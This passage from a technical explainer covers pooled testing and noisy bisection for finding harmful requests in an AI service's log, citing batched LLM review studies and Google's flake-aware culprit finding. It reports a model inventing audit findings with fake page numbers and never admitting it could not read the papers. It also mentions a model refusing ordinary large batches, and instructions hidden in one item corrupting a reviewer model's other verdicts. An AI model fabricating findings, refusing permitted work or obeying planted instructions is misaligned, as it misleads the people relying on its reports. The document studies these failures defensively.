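*Group Testing Based Detection of Web Service DDoS Attackers* (Nashat, Jiang and Kameyama, 2010) criticises live baiting for a high probability of false positives in services with very many clients. Khattab, however, emphasises that the number of virtual servers depends on the number of attackers, not the number of clients. This is true if the aim is a fixed error probability per client. For 100 attackers, about 2,500 virtual servers reduce that probability to 1 in 10,000, however many clients there are. But a service with 10 million clients would still block about 1,000 innocent ones.

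To limit the number of innocent clients blocked, an operator needs more virtual servers as the service grows, but not many more. With 10 million clients and about 4,400 virtual servers, one innocent client would be wrongly identified on average if the test results were correct. Making the results that reliable is difficult, because adding virtual servers doesn't stop legitimate bursts from overloading them.

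### A guarantee for every possible harmful set

Random pools work for most harmful sets, but for a few sets they leave innocent requests on the list. A *k*-disjunct matrix avoids this. In such a matrix, for any request and any *k* others, some pool contains that request and none of the others. Whichever *k* requests are harmful, each innocent one then appears in at least one negative pool, so COMP always finds exactly the harmful set.

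The investigator can use polynomials to build such a matrix for the example log. Each request gets a different polynomial of degree at most three, with whole-number coefficients from 0 to 36. There are 37^4 of these, or about 1.87 million, which is enough for a million requests. The investigator then evaluates each polynomial at *x* = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 30, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 37. For each *x* there are 37 pools, one for each possible remainder, and each request goes into the pool for its remainder. This makes 31 × 37 = 1,147 pools, and each request is in 31 of them.

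Because 37 is prime, two different polynomials of degree at most three have the same remainder for at most three of these values of *x*. A harmful request can therefore share at most three pools with a given innocent one, and ten harmful requests can make at most 30 of its pools positive. The innocent request has 31 pools, so at least one is negative, which shows that the request is innocent.

With ten harmful requests in the log, the polynomial method needs about three times as many tests for its guarantee as random pools need to leave one expected false attribution. The gap widens as harmful requests become more common. With 100 harmful requests, random pools need about 3,770 tests, about ten times as many as with ten. The polynomial method, adjusted to use as few tests as it can, needs 42,411, which is 37 times as many as with ten.

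A better construction might use fewer tests, but the number would still follow this pattern. Chan and colleagues note that with fixed pools, identifying any possible set with certainty requires a number of tests that grows at least as fast as *k*² × log *n*/log *k*. If a small chance of error is acceptable, a number proportional to *k* × log *n* is enough.

The stronger guarantee is rarely worth so many extra tests for searching an existing log. The investigator can draw the pools at random after the requests have arrived, so the pools are unlikely to fail, whichever requests are harmful. If they do leave a few extra suspects, testing those individually adds far fewer tests than a disjunct matrix would.

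### Allowing only misses or only false attributions

An investigator may consider one kind of error much worse than the other. *Optimal Non-Adaptive Group Testing with One-Sided Error Guarantees* (McMorrow and Scarlett, 2025) gives two examples. Avoiding false accusations is especially important when tracing illegal activity. When containing a dangerous disease at an early stage, quarantining a few healthy people may be acceptable to avoid missing anyone who is infected.

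They ask how many tests a fixed design needs under each of two rules. The first rule lets the design miss a small share of the harmful items but not flag any innocent ones. The second lets it flag a few innocent items but not miss any harmful ones. They assume that test results are always correct, and they allow a vanishingly small chance of breaking the rule.

Their results describe what happens as the number of items *n* becomes very large and the number of harmful ones grows as *n*^θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. A million requests with ten harmful ones correspond to θ = 1/6, and with 1,000 harmful ones to θ = 1/2. The following table gives the fewest tests that any fixed design needs, as a multiple of the counting bound:

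| What the design must achieve | θ = 1/6 (10 in a million) | θ = 1/2 (1,000 in a million) | θ = 2/3 (10,000 in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the exact set | 1 | 1.44 | 2.89 |
| Miss nothing, with a few false attributions | 1 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Make no false attribution, with a few misses | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The figures are limits for very large logs, so they don't give exact numbers of tests for a log of a million items. But they show that when harmful items are fairly common, the number of tests can be brought down to the counting bound by letting the design miss a few harmful items, but not by letting it flag a few harmless ones.

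This is because some items appear only in pools that other harmful items already make positive, so we can't tell from the results whether these hidden items are harmful. With as few tests as the counting bound allows, only a small share of the harmful items are hidden, but the hidden innocent items far outnumber all the harmful ones. A design can leave all the hidden items off its list if it may miss a few harmful ones, but otherwise it would have to include them all, and most of those would be innocent.

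McMorrow and Scarlett's method for avoiding false attributions with so few tests is impractical because it searches every possible harmful set of the right size. DD is fast, but it needs about 1.44 times as many tests for its guarantee when harmful items are common. McMorrow and Scarlett leave open whether a fast method can do as well as theirs. For the other problem, fast methods reach the minimum number of tests, and COMP does so when θ is at least 1/2.

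They also show that accepting a larger share of misses reduces the number of tests in proportion. Finding 80% of the harmful items takes about 80% as many tests. The method does this by leaving about 20% of the items out of the search and treating them as harmless.

For a log like the example, the choice between these aims hardly affects the minimum number of tests. Finding the exact set becomes harder only when θ exceeds about 0.41, or about 280 harmful requests in a million. Below that, allowing either kind of error gains an investigator little beyond the tests saved by leaving out part of the log.

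### Pools for routing and pools for reading

With *q* = 1/11, each random pool for the example log holds about 91,000 requests, and each request is in about 35 of the 387 pools. Live baiting can use pools like these because the clients have to send their requests anyway. The operator only decides where the requests go and counts how many each virtual server drops.

Large pools can also work in a replay test if the system can process tens of thousands of requests in a single replay. With 290 pools, five minutes per replay and 100 replays running at a time, the tests would take 15 minutes. Separately replaying each of the few requests they identify would add five minutes, for a total of 20. The five-stage design took 25 minutes under the same conditions.

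In some systems, the investigator isn't allowed to examine items individually. In federated learning, many clients train a shared model on their own data and send the changes to a central server. Secure aggregation protects the clients' privacy by showing the server only the combined changes of a group, but this makes it harder to find a client that is deliberately corrupting the model. *FedGT* puts the clients into overlapping groups, tests each group for malicious clients, and decodes the results to decide which clients to remove. The size, number and overlap of the groups determine how much privacy the clients give up in return for security.

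Such large pools are useless if a model has to read the requests, because they far exceed what fits in one call and the model would have to read the whole log about 35 times.

With pools of at most 25 requests, an investigator can still avoid a second round by putting every request into two pools, with no two requests sharing both. An innocent request then stays on COMP's list only if both of its pools contain a harmful request. The chance of this is about 1 in 17 million, so the expected number of false attributions in the example log is about 0.06. But this method takes 80,000 tests, compared with 40,250 for Dorfman's method with the same cap, and the model processes every request twice.

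## Many items in one model call: image moderation and batched text review

Image researchers have reduced the computation that pooled tests need by merging several pictures inside a neural network, so that most of the processing happens once per pool. But a language model that receives 25 requests in one prompt still processes every word of all 25.

### Merging images inside a network

Social media companies check millions of uploaded images for things like weapons and nudity, which few of the images contain. In *Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning*, Liang and Zou (2020) applied Dorfman's two-stage idea to this task. Their network tested up to 16 images in one pass. They report that this cut computation by over 73% and improved detection.

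Ghosh, Saxena and Rajwade (2023), in *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation*, point out that this result came from one test set with only 50 inappropriate images, each tested once. They built a version that returns a count instead of a yes or no and tested it on much larger sets.

Their network has five stages. Each stage turns the output of the one before into a new array of numbers, called a feature map, that describes what the picture contains. The network handles a pool of eight images as follows:

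1. It runs each image through the first three stages separately, which gives eight feature maps.
2. It merges the eight maps into one by keeping the largest of the eight values at every position.
3. It runs the last two stages once, on the merged map.
4. It gives a score to each possible number of objectionable images from 0 to 8, and the highest score is the result.

Because merging keeps the largest value, a strong sign of a gun in one image can survive, but strong features in the other images may hide a weak sign. The researchers trained the network to count using artificial pools whose contents they knew. It counted the images that contained guns, not the guns themselves. In 97 of 100 pools where one image showed two firearms, it correctly gave a count of one.

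Each set of 100 images goes into 50 pools of eight under a fixed design, with every image in four pools and no two images sharing more than one pool. The network computes each image's feature map once and uses it in all four pools. Liang and Zou's version had to recompute the map for every pool, which made more than two pools per image impractical.

### Decoding counts

COMP, the decoding method that clears every item in a negative pool, uses only the yes-or-no part of a result. Counts allow a method that also tolerates mistakes. One of the two decoders that Ghosh and colleagues favour looks for the set of images that makes the following sum as small as possible:

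sum over all pools of (reported count − count the set would produce)² + *λ* × (number of images in the set)

The number *λ* is a penalty for each flagged image, which the researchers chose by trying several values on separate data. Suppose a firearm image is the only objectionable image in its four pools, and the network outputs 1, 1, 1 and 0 for them, so the last output is wrong. If the decoder flags the image, three pools fit and one is off by one, so the sum is 1 + *λ*. If it flags nothing, three pools are off by one, so the sum is 3. The decoder therefore flags the image whenever *λ* is below 2. COMP would have cleared the image because one pool was negative.

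Counts also help avoid flagging innocent images. If an innocent image happens to share each of its four pools with a different firearm, all four pools are positive and COMP flags the image. But if each pool has a count of one, the four firearms already explain the results, and flagging the innocent image too would make the fit worse.

The second decoder is similar, but it gives each image a value between 0 and 1 and flags those above a threshold. It found more of the objectionable images than the first decoder but also flagged more innocent ones.

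### What the image pools saved and missed

The main test mixed film stills of firearms with ordinary photographs. Ghosh and colleagues assembled sets of a million images at nine firearm prevalences from 0.1% to 10%. They had only 931 different firearm images, so the same ones appeared many times alongside different images.

Testing every image individually took 98 minutes on one graphics card. The table gives the times for Dorfman's design with pools of eight and for the counting network. The table's last column, which is calculated from the pool design rather than measured, shows how many innocent images COMP would flag even if every pool's result were correct.

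| Prevalence | Dorfman, pools of 8 (minutes) | Counting network (minutes) | Innocent images COMP would flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 35 | 50 | 0 |
| 1% | 39 | 50 | 21 |
| 2% | 44 | 50 | 300 |
| 3% | 49 | 50 | 1,300 |
| 4% | 53 | 50 | 3,700 |
| 5% | 57 | 50 | 7,900 |
| 10% | 72 | 50 | 67,000 |

The counting network takes about 50 minutes at any prevalence because its pools are fixed, whereas Dorfman's design needs more retests as prevalence rises. Ghosh and colleagues cite prevalences of 0.03% to 0.14% for Facebook and 6% for Reddit. Based on these times, Dorfman's design would be faster for Facebook and the counting network for Reddit.

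Both count decoders also had much higher sensitivity than COMP or Dorfman's design, which miss every objectionable image in a pool that the network wrongly labels negative. These errors were more common at low prevalence, where a positive pool usually contains just one objectionable image and the network may miss it. Searching a request log would probably run into the same problem, since nearly every positive pool there would contain just one harmful request.

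A variant of COMP that flags an image when at least three of its four pools are positive can also recover from one missed pool, but it flags more innocent images as prevalence rises. At 10% prevalence, it would flag about 35% of the innocent images in this design even if every pool result were correct, compared with about 7% for ordinary COMP.

The network also flagged about 2% of the pools that had no objectionable image. These false positives matter little when objectionable images are common, but the same error rate would require a lot of retesting in the example log, where only ten of the million requests are harmful. Dividing the log into pools of eight gives 125,000 pools, of which about 2,500 would be falsely positive. The investigator would have to retest the 20,000 harmless requests in those pools, as well as the 80 requests in the pools that contain the harmful ones.

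Off-topic images were harder to detect because nobody can train a network on every kind of unwanted picture. On a tennis forum, for example, anything except tennis is off topic. Ghosh and colleagues therefore modelled what pools of allowed images look like and measured how unusual each new pool was. This method wrongly flagged about 11% of clean pools. In a test with car pictures at 10% prevalence, Dorfman's design took 466 seconds for 100,000 images, while testing every image individually took 437 seconds.

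An alternative to pooling is to use less compute for each test. The researchers tried this by shrinking the images to a quarter of their area and testing them individually. This produced more false positives than either of their count decoders did with full-size images.

Pooling reduces computation by less than it reduces the number of tests. At a prevalence of 0.1%, Dorfman's design with pools of eight needs about 13% as many tests as individual testing, but it took 35% of the time because every image still has to go through the first three stages. The counting network runs the last two stages half as often as individual testing would and uses about 61% of the computation, which implies that the last two stages account for about 78% of the computation and the first three for 22%. Larger pools can't reduce the total below that 22%.

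No one seems to have directly followed up on this experiment since 2023. The method requires changing a network's internals and retraining it, so it can't be used on models that companies offer only as a service.

### One verdict per batch or one per request

Text requests are usually batched by putting many of them, say 25, into one prompt. An investigator can then ask the model for one verdict on the whole batch, which is a pooled test, or for a separate verdict on each request, which amounts to 25 review tests that share a prompt. Separate verdicts need no decoding, because the model's answer already shows which requests are suspect.

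In the main studies of 2026, models answered separately for each item, so the results don't directly show how often a model would overlook one harmful request when it gives only one answer for the whole batch.

Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (*Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, 2026) tested eight commercial models on 3,962 tweets about content moderation that human experts had labelled. The models had to decide, for example, whether a tweet was relevant to the subject and which position it took. The researchers put 1, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 tweets into each prompt and compared the answers with the human labels.

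Six of the eight models lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy with batches of up to 100, while the cost fell by over 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even with 1,000 tweets per prompt. Google's and Alibaba's models lost 3 to 4 points at that size. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost 27 to 36 points at the largest sizes, and many of their answers were not in a usable format. GPT-5-nano sometimes refused large batches until the researchers added an instruction to comply.

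The researchers also asked for several kinds of label at once. With 25 tweets per prompt, asking for ten labels per tweet instead of one lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points for every model except GPT-5-nano. Asking for 25 labels lowered it by 1.6 to 6.1 points for seven of the models. Lengthening the prompt with background text did not have this effect, so the loss came from the number of tasks, not the length of the prompt.

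These results are encouraging for estimating what share of tweets takes a certain position, but they are much weaker evidence about searching for something rare. In the relevance task, 59% of the tweets were relevant. In the example log, a model that called every request harmless would be 99.999% accurate without finding any of the harmful ones.

### Different neighbours, different verdicts

The tweet experiment could not show whether a verdict depends on the other texts in the prompt, because the researchers shuffled the tweets once and kept that order throughout. Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested this in *Judged in Company*. They randomly divided 2,000 social media comments into batches of 25 and asked a model to rate how harmful each comment was, then reshuffled the comments into new batches and asked again. They did the same with 2,000 short student answers to be graded and 2,000 reviews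 to be given star ratings.

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, marked one correct student answer as correct when it graded the answer alone, only partly correct in two random batches, and correct again in a third. It assigned a high probability to its verdict each time.

Reshuffling changed 11–22% of the harm and grading decisions made by five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since small models are sensitive to trivial changes. Renaming the item labels or rewording the instructions changed 4.2–8.4% of the decisions. The effect of reshuffling was clearly larger in every case, by 6.5 to 13.3 points. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6–15% of their decisions.

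For star ratings, only 2.9–3.9% of the decisions changed. It is usually obvious whether a review is favourable, but often debatable whether a comment is harmful. Most requests in an ordinary log are probably more like the reviews, because they are clearly harmless, such as a request for a recipe. But borderline requests can still far outnumber harmful ones. If just 1% of the example log were borderline and 15% of those verdicts depended on the shuffle, the shuffle alone would move about 1,500 requests on or off the list of suspects, compared with only ten harmful requests in the whole log.

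In a batch of 25 comments, a language model writes its verdict on the twelfth after processing the other 24 comments and writing eleven verdicts. Xie and Alanwar separated the influence of the other comments from that of the earlier verdicts by stopping the model just before a verdict and editing what came before. Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of the decisions, and replacing only the neighbouring comments changed 9–26%. Verdicts on the first comment in a batch, which no other verdict precedes, were much more stable.

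Smaller batches helped only a little. With five items per prompt, 9–16% of the decisions differed from those the model made when given each item alone, compared with 12–23% with fifty items per prompt.

### How accuracy can hold while verdicts change

The two studies used different models and tasks, so commercial models might well have changed fewer verdicts. But the studies' results would be compatible even if the models had been the same, because average accuracy depends on how many decisions are wrong, not on which ones.

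Suppose a model judges 1,000 comments in two different shuffles and gets 250 wrong each time. Its accuracy is 75% in both. If 175 comments are wrong both times, then 75 are wrong only in the first shuffle and another 75 only in the second. The model has changed its verdict on 150 comments, or 15%, without any change in accuracy. In general, if *a* and *b* are the shares of yes-or-no decisions that are wrong in each shuffle and *c* is the share that are wrong in both, then

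share of decisions that change = *a* + *b* − 2*c*

With an error rate of 25% in both shuffles, this can be anything from zero to 50%.

AUROC, another common measure, also hides the problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Between single items and batches of 25, it changed by only −0.033 to +0.010 in the five smaller models. Xie and Alanwar explain this with a simple model in which each comment has a score and the system flags those above a threshold. The neighbours move every score a little, which hardly affects the ranking but can push comments close to the threshold across it. If the neighbours account for 1% of the variation in scores and the threshold is in the middle, about 4.5% of the decisions change. If they account for 10%, about 14.4% change, because the number of changed decisions grows with the square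 root of the neighbours' influence.

Batching can also shift a model's threshold for flagging content. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when given them one at a time but 31% in batches, although it ranked them about as well. Granite went from 59% to 43%, while GLM-4 stayed at 48%. An investigator who has measured a model's sensitivity on single requests therefore cannot assume it will be the same in batches. Xie and Alanwar cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 labelled violent speech less often as batches grew.

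Reviewing each batch in different orders and taking a majority vote removes surprisingly few of the changes caused by shuffling. With nine orderings, which take nine times as many model calls, 52–60% of the changes between two shuffles remained. Majority verdicts from fifteen completely different batches also still differed from the single-item verdicts on 12.6% of decisions, compared with an average of 16% for verdicts from one batch. However, the single-item verdict isn't always better. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority verdict matched the human label more often where the two differed.

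Another reason to review logged requests separately is that some of their writers may want to mislead the reviewer. Xie and Alanwar mention earlier work in which instructions hidden in one item corrupted a model's answers to other items in the same prompt. If each request has its own prompt, a hidden instruction can only affect the verdict on the request that contains it.

### Planted errors and invented findings

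A small study seems to show a much worse failure. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of a set of academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them.

| Papers per prompt | Papers in total | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
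| 1 | 2 | 3 of 6 |
| 3 or 7 | 10 | 18 of 30 |
| 8 | 48 | 4 of 144 |

In the largest batches, the model found almost none of the planted errors but listed absurd phrases that appeared in none of the papers, including "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster". It gave page numbers for them and never reported being unable to read something.

The eighth paper seems unlikely to have caused this, since the model found 15 of the 21 planted errors in the batch of seven. The model also had to fetch every paper from a web address, so it may have failed to open many of them. Parekh and colleagues call this the main weakness of their design. They used one model and ran each test once, so the figure of 4 in 144 is weak evidence of how many documents a model can handle when the text is in the prompt.

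The invented findings are still a useful warning because they had the same format as the real ones. Parekh and colleagues recommend using a program to check that every passage a model quotes appears in the source. An investigator can easily do this with a request log by requiring the model to give the request's identifier and quote the harmful words, then discarding any finding whose quotation doesn't appear in that request.

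That check catches invented findings but not missed ones. To measure how often the model misses harmful requests, an investigator can plant known ones in the batches, as the study did with errors in papers, and vary their positions and neighbours. Harmful requests that resemble ordinary ones are the most informative to plant. In the study's batches of up to seven papers, the model found 75% of the absurd phrases but only half of the reversed claims.

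### Several questions about one long session

When items are very long, it can make more sense to combine several questions about one item in a call than to combine several items. For example, a provider might want to know whether an agent's session involved fraud, an attack on a server or stolen passwords. It can ask these questions in separate calls or in one call.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared asking a model about one criterion per call with asking about several. It tested this on research reports, which averaged about 7,100 tokens, and records of coding agents, which averaged about 49,400. Human annotators had determined whether each output met each criterion. With the reports, asking about several criteria at once changed accuracy only slightly, sometimes for the better. With the coding records, all six models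 tested became less accurate once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more.

This loss is much larger than the one Pipal and colleagues found when they asked for ten labels per tweet. This is probably because a tweet has all its evidence in one place, while a model judging whether a coding agent followed a rule may have to check tool calls, edits and failed attempts throughout the record.

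Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, also found lower accuracy in seven of eight comparisons when a model judged all criteria together, for answers to medical and scientific questions. They measured accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models, not human labels. The smaller of their two judges, with 3 billion parameters, became more likely to mark a criterion as met, whether or not it was. The larger judge changed much less. In a search for harmful requests, a shift like the smaller judge's would produce more false positives. Gemma-4 shifted the other way when judging comments in batches, so an investigator has to measure the effect for the particular model and task.

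### What batching saves when a model reads

Suppose the instructions take *S* tokens, each request takes *L* tokens, and each prompt contains *k* requests. Reviewing a request alone takes *S* + *L* tokens of input. In a batch, it takes

*S*/*k* + *L*

Larger batches reduce only the first term.

Providers now also offer prefix caching, which reduces the cost of repeating the same instructions. The provider stores the model's processing of the text at the start of a prompt and reuses it for later prompts that begin the same way. According to Xie and Alanwar, cached text costs at most a tenth of the normal input price on Anthropic's models and OpenAI's newer ones. If the cached price is a fraction *r* of the normal one, a request with its own prompt costs as much as *rS* + *L* ordinary tokens.

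Take instructions of 1,500 tokens and requests of 300. Pipal and colleagues list the 2026 price of Claude Haiku 4.5 as $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. With *r* = 0.1, these are the input costs for the example log of a million requests, leaving out the small cost of storing the instructions:

| How the model reads the requests | Tokens charged per request | Cost for the example log |
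|---|---|---|
| One per prompt | 1,500 + 300 = 1,800 | $1,800 |
| 25 per prompt | 60 + 300 = 360 | $360 |
| One per prompt, instructions cached | 150 + 300 = 450 | $450 |
| 25 per prompt, instructions cached | 6 + 300 = 306 | $306 |

Batching alone reduces the cost by 80%, while caching alone reduces it by 75% and keeps every request separate. With caching, giving each request its own prompt costs $90 more than batching without a cache, or $144 more than batching with one. For a search that could lead to someone's account being suspended, that seems a small price for verdicts that don't depend on how the requests were shuffled.

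Caching is cheaper than uncached batching when *r* is less than 1/*k*. With *r* = 0.1, that is true for batches of fewer than ten. A batch of five, for example, uses 600 tokens per request. On an investigator's own hardware, reusing the instructions takes almost no compute, so single requests use about as much compute as requests in the most efficient batches.

To be cached, the instructions must come before the request, since the cache covers only the start of the prompt. They must also be long enough. Xie and Alanwar give minimum lengths of 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model, so 1,500 tokens would be too short for some. In that case, longer instructions can reduce the cost. If the minimum is 4,096 tokens, an investigator could add worked examples until the instructions reach it. Each request would then cost the equivalent of about 710 uncached tokens, compared with 1,800 for the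 shorter instructions without a cache.

Output adds to these costs. A verdict of ten tokens per request costs $50 for the whole log. One verdict per batch of 25 would cost $2, so this kind of pooled test saves only $48 over separate verdicts in the same batches. If the model writes 200 tokens of reasoning about each request, the output costs $1,000, more than the input in most of these designs. Batching reduces that cost only if the model reasons less about each request, which may make it miss more.

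Batching also saves less when requests are longer. Tweets are very short, which helps explain why Pipal and colleagues could save over 80%. If each request takes 3,000 tokens, batches of 25 save 32%. For agent sessions as long as the coding records, batches of 25 would save less than 3%, even if they fitted into one prompt.

For such sessions, the session itself is the text worth reusing. Suppose an investigator has five questions of 100 tokens each about a session of 49,400 tokens. Asking them in separate calls takes 247,500 input tokens, and asking them together takes 49,900. But if the session comes first in the prompt and the provider caches it, five separate calls cost about as much as 69,700 uncached input tokens. The investigator can then avoid the loss of accuracy that Peng and colleagues found by paying about 40% more than for a single combined call, instead of about five times as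 much.

### Pools that cost no more than one item

Whether a model reads text, compares images or runs a whole system again, the cost of a test usually has a fixed part *F* and a part *V* for each item in the pool. A pool of *g* items then costs *F* + *gV*, or *F*/*g* + *V* per item. Testing items individually costs *F* + *V* each. Even with enormous pools and no retests, pooling can therefore save at most a share of

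*F*/(*F* + *V*)

The following figures come from the examples above, with blood tests and replays added for comparison:

| Test | Largest possible saving from pooling |
|---|---|
| Analysing a mixture of blood samples | nearly 100% |
| Replaying a system, if a run takes the same time with any number of requests | nearly 100% |
| Reading 300-token requests with 1,500 tokens of instructions | 83% |
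| Ghosh and colleagues' image network | 78% |
| Reading 300-token requests with cached instructions | 33% |
| Reading 49,400-token sessions with 1,500 tokens of instructions | 3% |

Pooling can cut the work from a million tests to a few hundred only when *V* is close to zero, so that a test takes the same amount of work whatever is in the pool. When a model reads the log, a better way of splitting the pools can reduce only the work of rechecking suspect requests, and a second reading by the same model may repeat the mistakes of the first.

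## Searching in time order with unreliable tests: how Google finds the code change that broke a test

The pools described so far can combine requests from any part of the log. If one request changed how a system behaved from then on, an investigator can instead use the order of the requests and test the system at different points in time. Programmers do this to find the change that broke a program, using a method called bisection. They start with an older version that works and a newer one that doesn't, then repeatedly halve the range of changes between them.

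*Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google finds the code change that broke a test when tests sometimes fail at random. Google keeps much of its code in one shared repository, where changes arrive in a single sequence. It can't run every test after every change, so it runs them at intervals. When a test passes in one run and fails in the next, any change in between may be the culprit.

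A test is flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same code, for example because the machine running it is sometimes overloaded. These false alarms can outnumber real faults. In *Discerning Legitimate Failures From False Alerts*, Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2021) examined about 1.2 million test failures in Chromium, an open-source browser that Google helps to maintain. In 81% of them, the test passed when rerun on the same version.

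### Why bisection blames innocent changes

Henderson and colleagues assume that a pass is always correct but a failure may be false. Suppose a search covers 1,000 changes, and number 700 broke the test. Bisection first tests the code as it stood after change 500, where the test should pass. If the test fails by chance, the search continues among the first 500 changes and never returns to number 700, so it identifies the wrong change.

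Bisection does even worse when the original failure was a false alarm and no change broke the test. Searching 1,000 changes takes ten tests, and a single false failure among them leads bisection to wrongly identify a change as the cause. If the test fails falsely 10% of the time, this happens in 65% of searches.

Running the test twice at each version, and counting the version as passing if either run passes, reduces the rate of false attributions to about 10% but doubles the work. If a test fails falsely half the time, two runs per version would still produce a false attribution in 94% of such searches.

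### The Bayesian search

Google's method keeps a probability that each change broke the test, and one more that no change did and the failure was a false alarm. These probabilities can start out equal. In practice, Google gives more weight to changes in files closely connected to the test, and uses past failures to estimate how likely a false alarm is.

Each result then updates the probabilities. Let *f* be the estimated probability that the test fails falsely.

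- If the test passes after change *k*, that change and all earlier ones are innocent, so their probabilities become zero.
- If it fails after change *k*, the culprit is probably *k* or an earlier change. The failure could only be false if the culprit came later or didn't exist, so the method multiplies the probabilities of those possibilities by *f*.

In both cases, the method then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

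To choose the next test, the method adds up the probabilities in time order until the total reaches 50%. It tests the change where this happens, or the one just before it if that one is still untested and the culprit could lie there or earlier. Testing the earlier change helps because naming a culprit requires a pass just before it as well as a failure at it. The search stops when the probability of one possibility exceeds a chosen threshold.

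In this example, there are seven changes, and number 6 broke the test. The test fails falsely 10% of the time, and the search stops when one change has a 95% probability of being the culprit. The table shows each change's probability, in per cent, after each test.

| Change tested | Result | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | No culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
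| 3 | fail (false) | 28.6 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 1 | pass | 0 | 40 | 40 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | pass | 0 | 0 | 66.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 3 | pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 6 | fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 6 | fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

After the first three tests, plain bisection would have identified change 3 as the cause. The Bayesian search gives that change a probability of only 67%, so it runs the test there again and finds the mistake. It repeats only the two tests whose results matter most, instead of running every test several times.

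### Accuracy and cost at Google

Google has too many test failures for people to investigate each one, so Henderson and colleagues checked the answers by rerunning tests many times. A test that fails falsely 10% of the time has a 1 in 100 million chance of doing so eight times in a row. They therefore ran each check at least eight times and repeated the whole procedure 17 hours later in case something temporary had affected the results.

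They then compared several versions of both methods on 13,600 test failures with verified answers. About 60% had a culprit, and the rest were false alarms. Every version of the Bayesian search was more accurate overall than every version of bisection, including one that ran each test eight times.

When a code change had broken the test, the full Bayesian method was right in about 97.5% of cases and single-run bisection in about 96.1%. The gap was much wider for false alarms, where bisection often identified a culprit although no change was responsible. The comparison may favour the Bayesian method somewhat, because the verified answers came from Google's production system, which already used Bayesian search.

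Single-run bisection needed the fewest test runs on average, and the full Bayesian method came second. For false alarms, the Bayesian method needed slightly fewer runs than single-run bisection. Its starting probabilities often lead it to rerun the version that originally failed, and a single pass there shows that the alarm was false. But a few searches with very flaky tests took far more runs than usual. Henderson and colleagues suggest that an organisation could limit the number of runs by not searching for culprits when a test is more than, say, 50% flaky.

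Better starting probabilities made the search more efficient but not more accurate. Accuracy improved when the researchers assumed that every test fails falsely at least 10% of the time, regardless of its record. An investigator unsure of a test's reliability should probably also assume that it is less reliable than it seems.

### Systems that change with use

The same search works on a request log if requests change the system, for example, when an assistant saves notes from earlier conversations or a service keeps updating its model. Such a system may behave well up to some request and badly after it.

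In Feng and colleagues' comparison, four small open models gave a harmful answer to the last request in an average of 47% of sessions with updates switched on and 34% with updates switched off.

To search such a log, the investigator restores the system as it was after request *m* and sends it the request that led to the flagged harmful output. If that output recurs, the triggering request is probably *m* or an earlier one. If it doesn't, the triggering request probably came after *m*.

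Restoring the system can take a lot of computation, because the investigator may have to reprocess all the requests up to *m*. Saved copies of the system reduce this work. If the provider saved one after every 10,000 requests in the example log, no test would have to process more than 10,000 requests.

A review test can supply the starting probabilities. *Fonte* (An, Hong and colleagues, 2022) did something similar for code. It scored each change by how closely it was connected to the code that the failing tests ran, then chose tests that halved the remaining suspicion instead of the number of remaining changes. This took fewer steps than ordinary bisection for about 98% of the bugs studied. The ordinary bisection searched the whole history, so part of the saving came from first discarding changes that couldn't have mattered.

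### How many tests errors add

Suppose each test gives the wrong result with probability *ε*, whether the right answer is yes or no, and that these errors are independent. Finding one request among *n* then takes about

log2 *n* / (1 − *H*(*ε*))

tests, where

*H*(*ε*) = −*ε* log2 *ε* − (1 − *ε*) log2(1 − *ε*)

*H* measures how much uncertainty the test's errors leave in a result. It is 0 if the test is never wrong and 1 if it is wrong half the time, which makes its results worthless. A perfect yes-or-no test provides up to one bit of information, and identifying one request among a million takes about 20 bits. With 10% errors, *H* is about 0.47, so each test provides only 0.53 bits and the search takes about 38 tests.

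| Error rate | Tests for one million requests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 |
| 1% | 22 |
| 5% | 28 |
| 10% | 38 |
| 20% | 72 |
| 30% | 168 |
| 40% | 686 |

The investigator needs a few more tests to be confident in the answer. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) gives a formula for the total number of tests, which is exact only for very long lists. For a million requests, tests that are wrong 10% of the time, and a 1% chance of naming the wrong request, the formula gives about 42 tests. A method from 1974 is guaranteed to need at most about 56 on average.

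Repeating the test at each step of an ordinary halving search takes many more tests than a Bayesian search. To keep the total risk of error below 1%, an investigator would need the majority result of 11 tests at each of the 20 steps, or up to 220 tests. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, compared the two approaches using very unreliable tests. On a list of a billion items, repetition took 2.3 times as many tests as their Bayesian method.

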